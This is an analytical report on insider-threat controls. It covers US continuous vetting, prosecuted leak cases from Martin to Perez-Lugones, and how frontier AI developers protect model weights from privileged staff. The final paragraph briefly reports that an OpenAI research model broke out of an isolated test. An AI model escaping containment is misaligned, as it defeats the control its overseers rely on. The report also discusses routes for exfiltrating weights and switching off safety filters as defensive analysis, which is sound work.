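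Continuous evaluation became a priority after two events in 2013, Snowden's leak and the September shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, where a contractor with a Secret clearance killed 12 people. The following March, the Department of Defense (2014) called for trials of ACES on people who were overdue for reinvestigation or whose work carried significant risk. It gave privileged users and contractors working on government sites as its two examples of risky work, and Snowden had been both.

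The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2014 then required the Director of National Intelligence to have cleared staff in the intelligence agencies monitored continually, and the act for fiscal year 2016 required agencies to run automated checks at least twice every five years. An executive order of January 2017 extended continuous evaluation to everyone eligible for access to classified information. A year later the Director, who oversees the clearance system, issued Security Executive Agent Directive 6, which set out how agencies were to enroll their people.

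At first, agencies had to do both the new checks and the old reinvestigations. Defense Department officials told GAO in 2017 that they could not afford both, ExecutiveGov reported. Reinvestigations, which agencies aimed to finish within 195 days, were already running late. In fiscal year 2012, 84 percent of the agencies GAO reviewed met that goal in at least three of the four quarters, but in 2016 only 22 percent did.

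Trusted Workforce 2.0, a government-wide reform of background checks that began in March 2018, replaced periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. No president repealed the 1995 order that requires periodic reinvestigation, but officials decided in February 2020 that enrolling someone in an adequate continuous vetting program would count as compliance (Jones, 2026, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*).

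The change took another six years. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations between January and March 2025 but only 73 between April and June 2026. At the end of that June, DCSA stopped offering them, with a few exceptions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of the reform. Cleared contractor staff still have to update their questionnaire every five years.

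### What the pilot studies found

The best-known evidence comes from an Army pilot of ACES that the White House cited in its 2014 review of the clearance system. ACES checked 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors and found unreported derogatory information about 21.7 percent of them. The Army suspended or revoked the clearances of about 100 people, or 3 percent of those checked, because their problems were serious enough, according to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014).

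Earlier trials, which Herbig and colleagues describe, flagged far fewer people.

| Pilot | People checked | Share flagged | What adjudicators did or said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2002 | 9,700 | 9.3 percent | More than half of those surveyed said the system raised too many minor issues |
| Seven Defense Department offices, 2004–2005 | 12,710 | 3 percent | They took some action in 23 percent of flagged cases |
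| Homeland Security staff between reinvestigations, 2007–2008 | 6,395 | 4.3 percent | They judged that the system could be an effective tool between reviews |
| Army, reported in 2014 | 3,370 | 21.7 percent | They suspended or revoked the clearances of 3 percent of those checked |

The share of people flagged depends heavily on the thresholds. After the Air Force trial, the researchers changed the rules on debts and other financial problems, which lowered the share to about 5 percent. The Army's 21.7 percent is therefore the share of people with at least one record that exceeded the Army trial's thresholds, not the share of clearance holders who pose a security risk.

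What adjudicators do about the alerts is a better guide to how much the alerts matter. In the 2004–2005 trial, adjudicators acted on fewer than a quarter of the flagged cases, or about 0.7 percent of everyone checked. The alerts were still useful, because adjudicators said they had learned something new or interesting in about 80 percent of the flagged cases. But the trials had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether continuous evaluation prevented any harm.

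### Alerts, revocations and time saved

By 2017 the Defense Department had enrolled about 500,000 people in continuous evaluation. Payne reported that 48 of them had lost their clearances because of what the system found. On average, it found the problem six years and four months before the next reinvestigation for people with a Secret clearance, and about a year and a half before for those with a Top Secret clearance.

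These time savings are real, but they are weak evidence of how well the system works. If problems arise evenly over a ten-year cycle, any check that notices them at once will find them five years early on average, or two and a half years early on a five-year cycle. Payne's figures are in the same range, so most of the time saved probably comes from checking people continuously, whatever the quality of the checks.

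The number of revocations, about 1 in 10,000 people, is harder to interpret. The Army had suspended or revoked the clearances of 3 in 100, a rate about 300 times as high. The Army's rate is higher partly because it includes suspensions, which are easier to impose than revocations. The department may also have used stricter thresholds for alerts, checked people with fewer problems, or had many cases still open. Because the gap is so large, neither figure reliably predicts what the system will find elsewhere.

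Enrollment then grew quickly. The Defense Department had enrolled all 3.6 million of its clearance holders by October 2021, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Defense One reported a total of about four million people in national security positions by December 2024.

Alerts grew faster than enrollment. GAO director Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told a House subcommittee that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 between April and June 2025. Jones measured the bars on an official chart and estimated that new alerts peaked near 125,000 in the following quarter, then fell to about 50,000 in the last three months of 2025. The council has not explained the fall, but a change in the rules or data sources is a more likely cause than a sudden improvement in the behavior of several million people.

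Meanwhile, the backlog of harder cases, which need an investigator to resolve them, grew from 9,000 to 27,000 alerts between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Such delays reduce the benefit of receiving an alert years early.

None of these figures separates privileged users from other staff. They may also provide little information about the NSA, because the alert counts come from DCSA's service, while the NSA has authority to investigate its own people and can use the intelligence community's separate system.

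### Missing measures and a delayed computer system

Since the program was new, GAO has asked for evidence that it works. In November 2017, GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no plans for monitoring the program or measuring its performance. HSToday reported that by March 2021 about three-quarters of eligible staff were enrolled, but the office still had not assessed the program's performance. GAO then suggested that Congress consider requiring the office to develop performance measures, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Reporting Central in GAO's Latest Recommendations* (2021).

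The data needed for such an assessment are also poor. For its December 2025 report, GAO examined 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies, including some on continuous vetting, and found that 39 percent were inaccurate and another 24 percent incomplete. About half of the inaccurate ones were off by 50 percent or more. GAO did not choose the agencies as a representative sample, but they are responsible for reporting on more than 90 percent of clearance holders.

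The government has also struggled to build the computer system meant to run continuous vetting. The Defense Department began work on the system, the National Background Investigation Services, in 2016 and planned to finish in 2019. The department missed several deadlines and paused the project in early 2024. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), a senator described the project's recent history as "literally" a disaster.

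Through fiscal year 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it was supposed to replace, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz testified that the target for finishing development was now fiscal year 2027. Until then, agencies rely on older systems. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their continuous vetting.

In 2026 the Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades. By June it had enrolled 78 percent of the workforce that the government vets. Most of those not yet enrolled are in lower-risk jobs, because people in national security positions were already enrolled. For people in national security positions, the problem is the quality of the checks, which are at the second of three planned stages. The council expects to reach the third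 stage, which draws on more data sources, in fiscal year 2028.

### Would the checks have flagged Snowden?

The House Intelligence Committee argued in 2014 that intelligence agencies might have prevented the leaks if they had continuously evaluated their employees and contractors. It listed foreign travel, foreign contacts, financial disclosures, and criminal and credit records as useful information. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists objected that the committee had not explained how any of these would have stopped Snowden, and wrote that none would have helped if Snowden was neither a spy nor after money.

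Aftergood is probably right about outside records. The public part of the committee's later review mentions no arrest or serious debt. It mentions that Snowden had traveled to China and Thailand, but many clearance holders travel abroad, and a trip reveals little about whether someone intends to leak. Some of his colleagues knew his political views, but credit bureaus don't record those.

The objection is weaker for the government's own records. A working alert from Scattered Castles would have reached the NSA three years before Snowden began copying files. The NSA might have ignored it, but a notice of another agency's doubts about him seems more likely to have stopped him than a check of his bank records.

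Record checks are better suited to finding insiders who spy for money. Herbig and colleagues point out that money had been the most common motive for American spies in the years before researchers began work on ACES, and many of the first databases the researchers added were financial. Such a system has a reasonable chance of detecting someone like Ames, but it could miss someone who leaks out of conviction or resentment and has no unpaid bills or arrests.

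According to Jones, the system produced about 1.13 new alerts per hundred enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about 4.5 per hundred. At that rate, four million clearance holders would generate roughly 180,000 alerts a year. If ten of them were planning to leak and their records looked like everyone else's, there would be about a 63 percent chance that the system would flag none of the ten in a given year. Even if they were five times as likely as others to be flagged, the system would flag only about two of them, among roughly 180,000 other alerts.

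The calculation counts each alert as a different person, and nobody knows how likely leakers are to have unusual records. The government could find out by checking which people convicted of leaking or spying the system would have flagged before their crimes. This would be a much better test than counting alerts, but no public study appears to have done it for the current system.

Replacing reinvestigations also loses information, because interviews can reveal things that no database contains. In the Homeland Security pilot, adjudicators evaluated 1,015 cases in detail. ACES flagged nothing in 30 cases that had a known problem, and 16 of the problems it missed had emerged only in an interview with the person concerned. The omissions were less serious than they sound, since none of the 30 people lost or failed to get a clearance.

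John Walker, the Navy officer who sold cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union, also feared interviews. He retired before his next reinvestigation because his former wife knew about his spying and might have told an investigator. Automated checks would not have included an interview with her. Even after retiring, Walker went on passing secrets that he got from friends and relatives who still had access.

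The reinvestigation of Snowden shows that interviews help only if investigators talk to the right people. Continuous vetting still allows interviews, but they usually follow an alert, so investigators are now less likely to interview the former boss of someone whose records are clean.

### Privacy and social media

People who apply for a clearance agree to be investigated, but critics of continuous evaluation can reasonably argue that agreeing to an investigation every five or ten years is different from agreeing to permanent monitoring of debts, travel and dealings with the police. The checks also draw on commercial databases, which can contain errors that the person has never had a chance to correct.

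Collecting so much information in one place creates another risk. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management's systems and compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people. A larger and more current collection would be a better target for a foreign intelligence service looking for officials with debts or secrets. GAO still has open recommendations on the cybersecurity of the system meant to replace the old ones.

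The government's main safeguard is that an analyst must confirm an alert before anyone loses a clearance over it. People who lose a clearance can appeal. Agencies must also tell the public what records they collect, as the Department of Homeland Security did in its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Continuing Evaluation System (ACES) Pilot* (2007). An unresolved alert can still do harm. According to ExecutiveGov, industry representatives complained in 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some contractor employees from moving to new jobs or programs. DCSA said it was collecting more information on how it resolves alerts, and that it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned.

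Social media is the most sensitive source, because posts can reveal a person's politics, religion and friendships. A 2016 directive from the Director of National Intelligence allows agencies to look at what clearance holders post publicly. It forbids them to ask for passwords, make people log in to private accounts or send friend requests to see more. Agencies must also generally discard what they happen to collect about other people.

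These limits protect privacy but make detection somewhat harder. A public post might reveal a grievance that bank and court records do not show, although angry opinions about the government are lawful and very common, so most alerts based on them would be false. Leakers also have good reason to avoid posting in public. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman whose leaks became public in 2023, shared classified material in a private online chat group. An agency following the directive could not have joined that group to watch him.

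## Did the reforms prevent or catch later leaks?

Since June 2013, prosecutors have charged at least ten people, four of whom worked at the NSA, in cases that test the new controls. The reforms did not end insider theft. The cases suggest that agencies have become fairly good at identifying a culprit once they know something is missing. There is weaker evidence that thefts have become smaller, and almost none on how many the controls prevented.

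The table lists the NSA cases first, then those at other agencies. The entries for Aurelio Perez-Lugones and Ian Brinksman describe accusations, not convictions.

| Person and role | Privileged access | When | How the material left | Controls that should have applied | How investigators found the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Martin, contractor at the NSA and other agencies | Not clear | Late 1990s to 2016 | Paper and digital files taken home | Removable media limits, bag checks, monitoring | Tip from an antivirus company |
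| Nghia Pho, NSA developer | Not clear | 2010 to 2015 | Paper and digital files taken home | Removable media limits, bag checks, monitoring | Not clear |
| Reality Winner, NSA contract linguist | No | May 2017 | One printed report, sent by mail | Monitoring of printing, bag checks | News outlet's inquiry, then print records |
| Jareh Dalke, NSA security designer | Not clear | 2022 | Sold to an undercover FBI agent | Vetting before hiring, monitoring | Undercover FBI operation |
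| Joshua Schulte, CIA developer | Yes | April 2016 | Copied from backups | Control over administrators' rights, monitoring | WikiLeaks publication, then forensic work |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard network technician | Not clear | 2022 to 2023 | Notes and printed pages | Monitoring, reports from colleagues | Documents spread online |
| Abraham Lemma, State Department IT administrator | Yes | 2021 to 2023 | Discs, printouts and notes | Removable media limits, monitoring | Apparently an internal security review |
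| Nathan Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency IT specialist | Probably | 2025 | Handwritten notes | Monitoring, bag checks | Tip to the FBI |
| Aurelio Perez-Lugones, contract system administrator | Yes | 2025 to 2026 | Printed screenshots and notes | Monitoring of privileged users | First lead not clear; print records are part of the evidence |
| Ian Brinksman, CIA contract developer | Not clear | Charged in 2026 | Not clear | Monitoring | Referral from the CIA |

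### Harold Martin and the thefts that ran for years

Martin worked for at least seven contracting companies and held clearances at several agencies, including the NSA. He admitted taking classified material from the late 1990s until August 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. FBI agents who searched his home and car in Maryland found six boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices.

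Prosecutors Rosenstein, Myers and Aaron (2016), in *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing*, estimated that the devices held at least 50 terabytes of information. At their rough figure of 10,000 pages per gigabyte, that is enough to hold about 500 million pages. They had not yet determined how much of the information was classified.

Martin made little effort to hide the papers. Many lay openly in his home office or in the car he parked in the driveway. He had written to his co-workers, apparently in 2007, that they were "missing most of the basics in security practice".

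Some of the documents Martin stole dated from 2016, so he was still taking classified material three years after the NSA began Secure the Net. But he had worked at several agencies, and the court papers don't show how much of the later material came from the NSA. His case is strong evidence against the government's controls as a whole, but weaker evidence against the NSA's.

Fortune (2019) noted that early accounts credited tighter NSA oversight with catching Martin, but Zetter (2019) reported for Politico that the lead came from Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company that the US government regarded as a threat. A Twitter account linked to Martin had sent two Kaspersky researchers cryptic messages that asked to speak to "Yevgeny", apparently the company's founder, and mentioned a "shelf life" of three weeks.

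Half an hour later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction NSA hacking tools, according to Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019). Arkansas Online's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest* reports that the researchers noticed the coincidence, identified Martin and told the NSA. This account and Zetter's each rely on two unnamed people, who may be the same two. If they are right, the NSA's monitoring had little to do with finding him.

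Martin came under suspicion as the source of the Shadow Brokers' tools, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* (2019). But he pleaded guilty only to keeping classified material, and the judge acknowledged there was no evidence he had meant to pass it on, DW reported. The source of the tools is still publicly unknown and could have been an insider or an outside hacker, so the release is weak evidence of how well the controls on administrators worked.

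Pho wrote software for the NSA's hacking unit. From 2010 to March 2015 he took Top Secret material home on paper and in digital form, and the NSA had to abandon some important work as a result, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. He received five and a half years in prison. The department did not explain how investigators found him.

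Pho and Martin both began stealing before the reforms, so controls the NSA introduced in 2013 could not have stopped them from starting. The agency could still have noticed the thefts afterward, and Pho continued for 21 months after Secure the Net began. Such people may be unusually hard for monitoring software to detect, because software that learns what is normal from someone who is already stealing can treat the theft as normal.

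### Reality Winner and a list of six names

Winner's case shows how quickly access records can identify a leaker. She was a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia. FBI agent Garrick (2017), in *Criminal Complaint*, set out the sequence:

1. On May 9, 2017, less than three months after starting the job, Winner printed a Top Secret intelligence report. She mailed it to an online news outlet a few days later.
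2. On May 30 the outlet contacted the agency about a coming story and gave it a copy. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out.
3. The agency checked who had opened the report and found that six people had printed it.
4. It examined the six people's desk computers. Only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet.
5. On June 3 an FBI agent interviewed her at home, and she admitted taking the report.

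Investigators interviewed Winner four days after the outlet asked the agency about the report, but the search began only because of that inquiry. Winner admitted that she had no work reason to read the report, and nothing stopped her from printing it or taking it out of the building.

The search was also fast because so few people had printed the report. If 600 people had printed it, or if Winner had not emailed the outlet from work, the records would have left investigators with many more suspects. Limiting who can open a document therefore reduces the number of people who might leak it and makes a leaker easier to find.

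Dalke's case raises a different problem, because he may have joined the NSA to steal secrets. The judge thought he had taken the job to sell them, AP reported. He worked there from June 6 to July 1, 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 21 Years in Prison*, and then sold classified information to an undercover FBI agent whom he believed to be a Russian official. Monitoring that compares people with their own past behavior has little data on someone who has been there for less than four weeks.

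### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's review

Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and had administrator rights on the network where his unit kept them. WikiLeaks began publishing the unit's files in March 2017. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for stealing the files and for other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

According to prosecutors, the CIA moved Schulte to another branch in 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. He then used his administrator rights to give himself control of a project he had left. Managers noticed, warned him and transferred administrator rights from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open on a server. On April 20, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his access, copy the unit's archive from the backups, return the system to its earlier state and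 delete hundreds of log files.

The managers had identified the right person and sensibly removed his rights, but doing so does not necessarily close a session that is already open. Schulte could also restore his own access without anyone else's approval. The separation of roles that Bob Toxen proposed for the NSA is meant to prevent administrators from doing that.

A CIA task force reviewed the theft in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version of its report in 2020. The task force found that users had shared administrator passwords, that the network had no effective controls on removable media, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. It could not determine how much Schulte had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

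The network also lacked thorough server logs and the user activity monitoring that the minimum standards required. The task force wrote that the CIA had been too slow to adopt safeguards that breaches at other agencies had shown to be necessary. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, almost a year after it happened. The task force concluded that if a foreign government had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

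### Jack Teixeira's colleagues

Teixeira maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. From 2022 he shared classified reports with an online chat group, first by typing out their contents and later by posting photographs of printed pages. The documents spread to other sites, and as the leak came to light, he told other members to delete their messages. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

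The Air Force's inspector general found that people in Jack Teixeira's unit had noticed warning signs months before his arrest. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified material. The next month his superiors ordered him to stop looking into intelligence that his job did not require. In January 2023 a colleague saw him looking at such intelligence again. A few people knew most of this and deliberately did not report all of it to security officials, partly because they thought the officials would overreact. The inspector general judged that a full report would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

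Teixeira's colleagues recognized that something was wrong and confronted him, unlike the colleague who accepted Snowden's answer about patches. But Teixeira's superiors treated it as a disciplinary matter and left his access in place. His unit also had no controls that would have flagged his printing, and people on the night shift sometimes worked unsupervised for hours.

### Abraham Lemma, an administrator who could move files

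Lemma held the job closest to Snowden's among the later thieves. He was a contractor who worked evenings as an IT administrator for the State Department's intelligence bureau. He was authorized to move classified files between classified systems, and unclassified files from a classified system to an unclassified one. On November 3, 2026, he pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass defense secrets to Ethiopia and agreed to a prison term of between 10 and almost 22 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026).

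The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (2023) describes how he opened other agencies' intelligence reports through the State Department's classified system, pasted passages into Word documents, deleted the classification markings and burned the documents to discs. He put more than 100 classified documents on discs between July 2022 and August 2023. At least twice, he used discs with green labels, which the department reserves for unclassified material, and carried them out in his clothing.

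Under State Department rules, he could use other agencies' classified systems only if a department employee had submitted a specific IT request. The department later confirmed that nobody had asked him to copy the reports, remove their markings or put them on discs. Its records also showed what he had opened and downloaded. Comparing those records with the help desk's requests would have shown that he was acting without a request, but nobody seems to have done this for about a year.

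HSToday reported that the intelligence bureau began a 60-day review of its own security in mid-April 2023. Teixeira's arrest apparently prompted the review, which appears to have led to Lemma. FBI agents then watched him take notes and discs out of the building on several days in August before they arrested him.

Nothing in the affidavit suggests that Lemma needed a second person's approval to use removable media. A decade after Snowden's disclosures, a contractor with administrator access at an agency other than the NSA could still burn secrets to a disc alone and take it home.

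### Notes, printouts and the cases of 2026

Controls on discs and USB drives do not stop someone from copying information by hand. Laatsch, the IT specialist from the Insider Threat Division, hid pages of handwritten notes in his clothing to get them out of his workplace. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*). His sentencing is due on January 27, 2027.

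The FBI began investigating the employee in March 2025 after receiving a tip, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. He had emailed a friendly foreign government offering secrets. An FBI agent posed as that government's representative, so no foreign government received the material. The published accounts don't indicate that his agency's software detected him, although he would have known a good deal about how to avoid it.

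Controls on files and storage devices cannot stop someone from repeating what they have heard. David Slater, a civilian employee at US Strategic Command, attended classified briefings on the war in Ukraine and passed on details through a foreign dating site in 2022, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations report *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*.

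The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026) describes Perez-Lugones as a Pentagon system administrator. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, FBI agent Johnson (2026) alleged that Perez-Lugones searched classified databases without authorization, pasted screenshots of reports into Word documents that had no classification markings, and printed them. Software that looks for such markings could easily have missed these documents.

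His employer's print system let it retrieve copies of the printed pages, while many such systems store only a file's name, its size and the time of printing, as The Intercept (2026) pointed out. One screenshot from October 28, 2025, showed only three of a report's four bullet points. Three days later, The Washington Post published an article quoting those three.

This is strong evidence for identifying a source, but it did not prevent further leaks. Prosecutors link five articles to Perez-Lugones, and four of them appeared before the FBI arrested him on January 8, 2026, ten weeks after the first article. The Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention* alleges that he told the reporter he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions. The government has not explained whether the articles, the print records or something else first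 drew attention to him.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Brinksman after a referral from the CIA. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) accuses him of giving secrets to a romantic partner who published them online. He allegedly opened reports unrelated to his work, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). The referral suggests the CIA found evidence itself, but the online articles may have prompted it to look.

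### Preventing theft, limiting it and finding the thief

The record on prevention is poor in the known cases, but this is to be expected because prevented thefts rarely lead to public trials. No public account describes a control that stopped any of these people from printing material, copying it to disc or carrying it out of the building. No account credits continuous evaluation with identifying any of them either, although Teixeira and Laatsch were presumably subject to its automated checks.

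More encouragingly, the known thefts that began after August 2016 were much smaller than those by Snowden, Martin and Schulte. Those three copied enormous amounts but had stopped by the end of that month. Of the later cases, Winner took one report, Lemma put somewhat more than 100 documents on discs, and Laatsch and Perez-Lugones relied on notes or printed pages.

Tighter controls on bulk copying could explain this. So could the thieves' aims, because Winner wanted to publish one report and Lemma mostly wanted material on Ethiopia. Lemma's equipment didn't limit him, since an ordinary 4.7-gigabyte DVD can hold about 47,000 pages by the rule of thumb prosecutors used in Martin's case.

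Agencies have done best at identifying people after a leak, and good records make a large difference once they know where to look. Investigators used print records to identify Winner within days, and detailed logs let the State Department reconstruct more than a year of Lemma's downloads. In the Schulte case, the network lacked proper monitoring, and investigators could not establish how much he took.

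But agencies often needed someone else to alert them: a journalist in Winner's case, an antivirus company in Martin's, WikiLeaks in Schulte's and a tipster in Laatsch's. Lemma's case is the best example of an agency finding a thief through its own review, but even that review followed a leak elsewhere. So besides keeping detailed records, agencies have to examine them before the secrets appear in public.

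### The case for the NSA's controls

Defenders of the NSA's reforms can point out that no publicly known case since 2013 involves an agency administrator copying files in bulk, as Snowden did. Pho was a developer who began removing classified material in 2010. Winner printed a single report, and Dalke worked at the agency for less than a month. Martin is the hardest case for this argument, but his thefts began in the 1990s and the public record does not establish that he was an NSA administrator.

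The claim is accurate, but how much it proves depends on how common such thefts were before the reforms. If an NSA administrator stole on Snowden's scale once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 52 percent chance of no such theft in the following 13 years, even without reforms. If the average were once every five years, the chance would be about 7 percent, and 13 years without such a theft would be good evidence that something had changed. Snowden is the only well-documented example, so nobody can estimate the earlier rate with any confidence.

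Lemma's case gives the defenders some further support. He had the kind of access Snowden had, apparently without a two-person rule, and used it to burn discs. That is what one would expect if the NSA's extra controls worked and other agencies had not copied them. But the comparison rests on one person at one department, and in 2021 NSA inspectors were still finding rooms without proper two-person access.

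### Why the known cases can mislead

The cases that reach court probably overrepresent insiders who go to journalists or make careless mistakes. Leaking to the press creates public evidence, but a spy may never attract attention if the client keeps quiet. Prosecutors may also avoid a trial that would reveal more secrets, and an agency can remove someone's clearance without announcing it.

Better detection can make a successful reform look like a failure. Suppose 20 insiders steal secrets in the decade before a reform, and the government catches four of them. In the next decade only ten insiders steal secrets, but the government catches six. Thefts have halved, yet known cases have risen by half. A fall in known cases would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean fewer thefts or worse detection.

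There is also no comparison group, because the government ordered every agency with classified networks to adopt the insider threat program. Other things changed over the same years, including the number of people with clearances and the ease of contacting a reporter through an encrypted app. Agencies adopted monitoring at different speeds, but too few thefts are known at any one agency to compare early adopters with late ones.

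Agencies could learn more by testing the controls directly. A few trusted employees could try to take harmless marked files out of the building by disc, by printer and on paper, without warning the guards or the analysts. If the agency stopped 30 out of 30 attempts, it could be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten similar attempts would succeed. This would not measure deterrence, but it would reveal failures that never lead to a court case.

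## How do frontier AI developers control their own privileged staff?

Like the NSA, companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) have some engineers and administrators who can access secrets that rivals and foreign governments would pay a great deal for. These employees don't need a security clearance for ordinary commercial work, and most public information about how the companies control them comes from the companies' own documents.

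### What an insider could take or alter

The most obvious target is an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model, and the developer can't filter the thief's requests, record them or close the account.

Weights are large files, so limiting outbound bandwidth can slow their theft. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the company capped outbound traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take at least nine days. But a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the cap wouldn't stop someone who can plug one into a machine with access to the weights.

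Training methods are much smaller than model weights. A description of a technique that makes models noticeably better might fit on one page, so a bandwidth limit would not slow its theft. An engineer could copy it out by hand, as Nathan Laatsch did with intelligence reports, or memorize it.

An insider can also misuse an unreleased model without copying it. Developers run new models internally before they sell them, sometimes with fewer restrictions. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release and that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

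Finally, an insider could change safety settings, for instance by switching off the filter that blocks help with biological weapons or by exempting an account from logging. Such changes may be harder to notice than theft because no data leaves the developer's systems.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, provides the usual yardstick for protecting weights. It defines five security levels (SL) by which attackers a company could probably stop.

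| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3, which should stop a disgruntled employee. At SL4 and SL5, a foreign intelligence service may be giving the employee money and technical help, and perhaps threatening them. RAND advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people authorized to access them and set up insider threat programs. It thought companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5.

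The scale is now more than two years old, but companies still use it. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision of its safety framework recommended security from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous models refer to SL4 and recommend that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This standard is demanding because a chief executive can order an exception and dismiss anyone who refuses to grant it.

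It is also a recommendation. The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it would like all developers to be required to do. Many other companies have published policies of this kind, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found measures to secure model weights in 11 of them. That count doesn't show how many companies have done what they promised.

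### What Anthropic and OpenAI report having in place

Anthropic went further in its 186-page risk report of August 2026. An appendix lists ten controls that protect its model weights, according to a security blogger's post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on May 28, describes that company's measures more briefly. The table compares what the two companies report.

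| Type of control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by more than one person | Two-party approval for access to weights | Multi-party approval |
| Limits on outbound data | Bandwidth limits | Restricted outbound connections, by default, where models run |
| Logging and monitoring | Central monitoring that looks for anomalies | Detailed logs and monitoring for anomalous activity |
| Proof of identity | Hardware security keys and authorized devices | Multi-factor authentication |
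| Time limits and reviews | Privileged cloud users must log in again every hour | Regular reviews of access controls |
| Staff screening | Not among the ten controls | Screening and training of employees and contractors |

Both companies have therefore adopted a form of the two-person rule for their most valuable files. OpenAI doesn't specify who gives approval, or whether one approval covers a single file or a month's access. These details largely determine whether the second person is a real obstacle.

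The other controls on Anthropic's list are segmented networks, restrictions on where weights may be stored, a block on privileged operations from unapproved locations, and binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs. An allowlist would have done little to stop Snowden, because the NSA had already approved the programs he used for bulk downloads.

The hourly login could have been more useful against Joshua Schulte, who restored his rights at the CIA through a session he had left open. A system that made him log in again within the hour and checked his current rights when he did would have shut him out. But an hourly login doesn't make an administrator's rights expire. An administrator with a valid hardware key can log in every hour for years and keep the same rights.

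In the public version of its report, Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls and did not say which six. Readers therefore cannot tell whether two-party approval applies to every copy of the weights or has exceptions that the company considers too sensitive to publish.

Anthropic is more open about which attackers its controls are designed against. The controls meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is different from RAND's SL3. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers.

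"Sophisticated" is slightly misleading here. When Anthropic revised the standard in May 2025, it used the term for insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request more access. If that definition still applies, a system administrator with access like Snowden's would count as sophisticated even if his methods were ordinary. The ten controls might well stop him, but Anthropic does not claim that they would.

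OpenAI's most recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), is mainly about containing models. The company wrote it after one of its research models broke out of an isolated test in July. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains frontier models on computers with no internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. An employee trying to send weights out from there would face the same barriers as the model.

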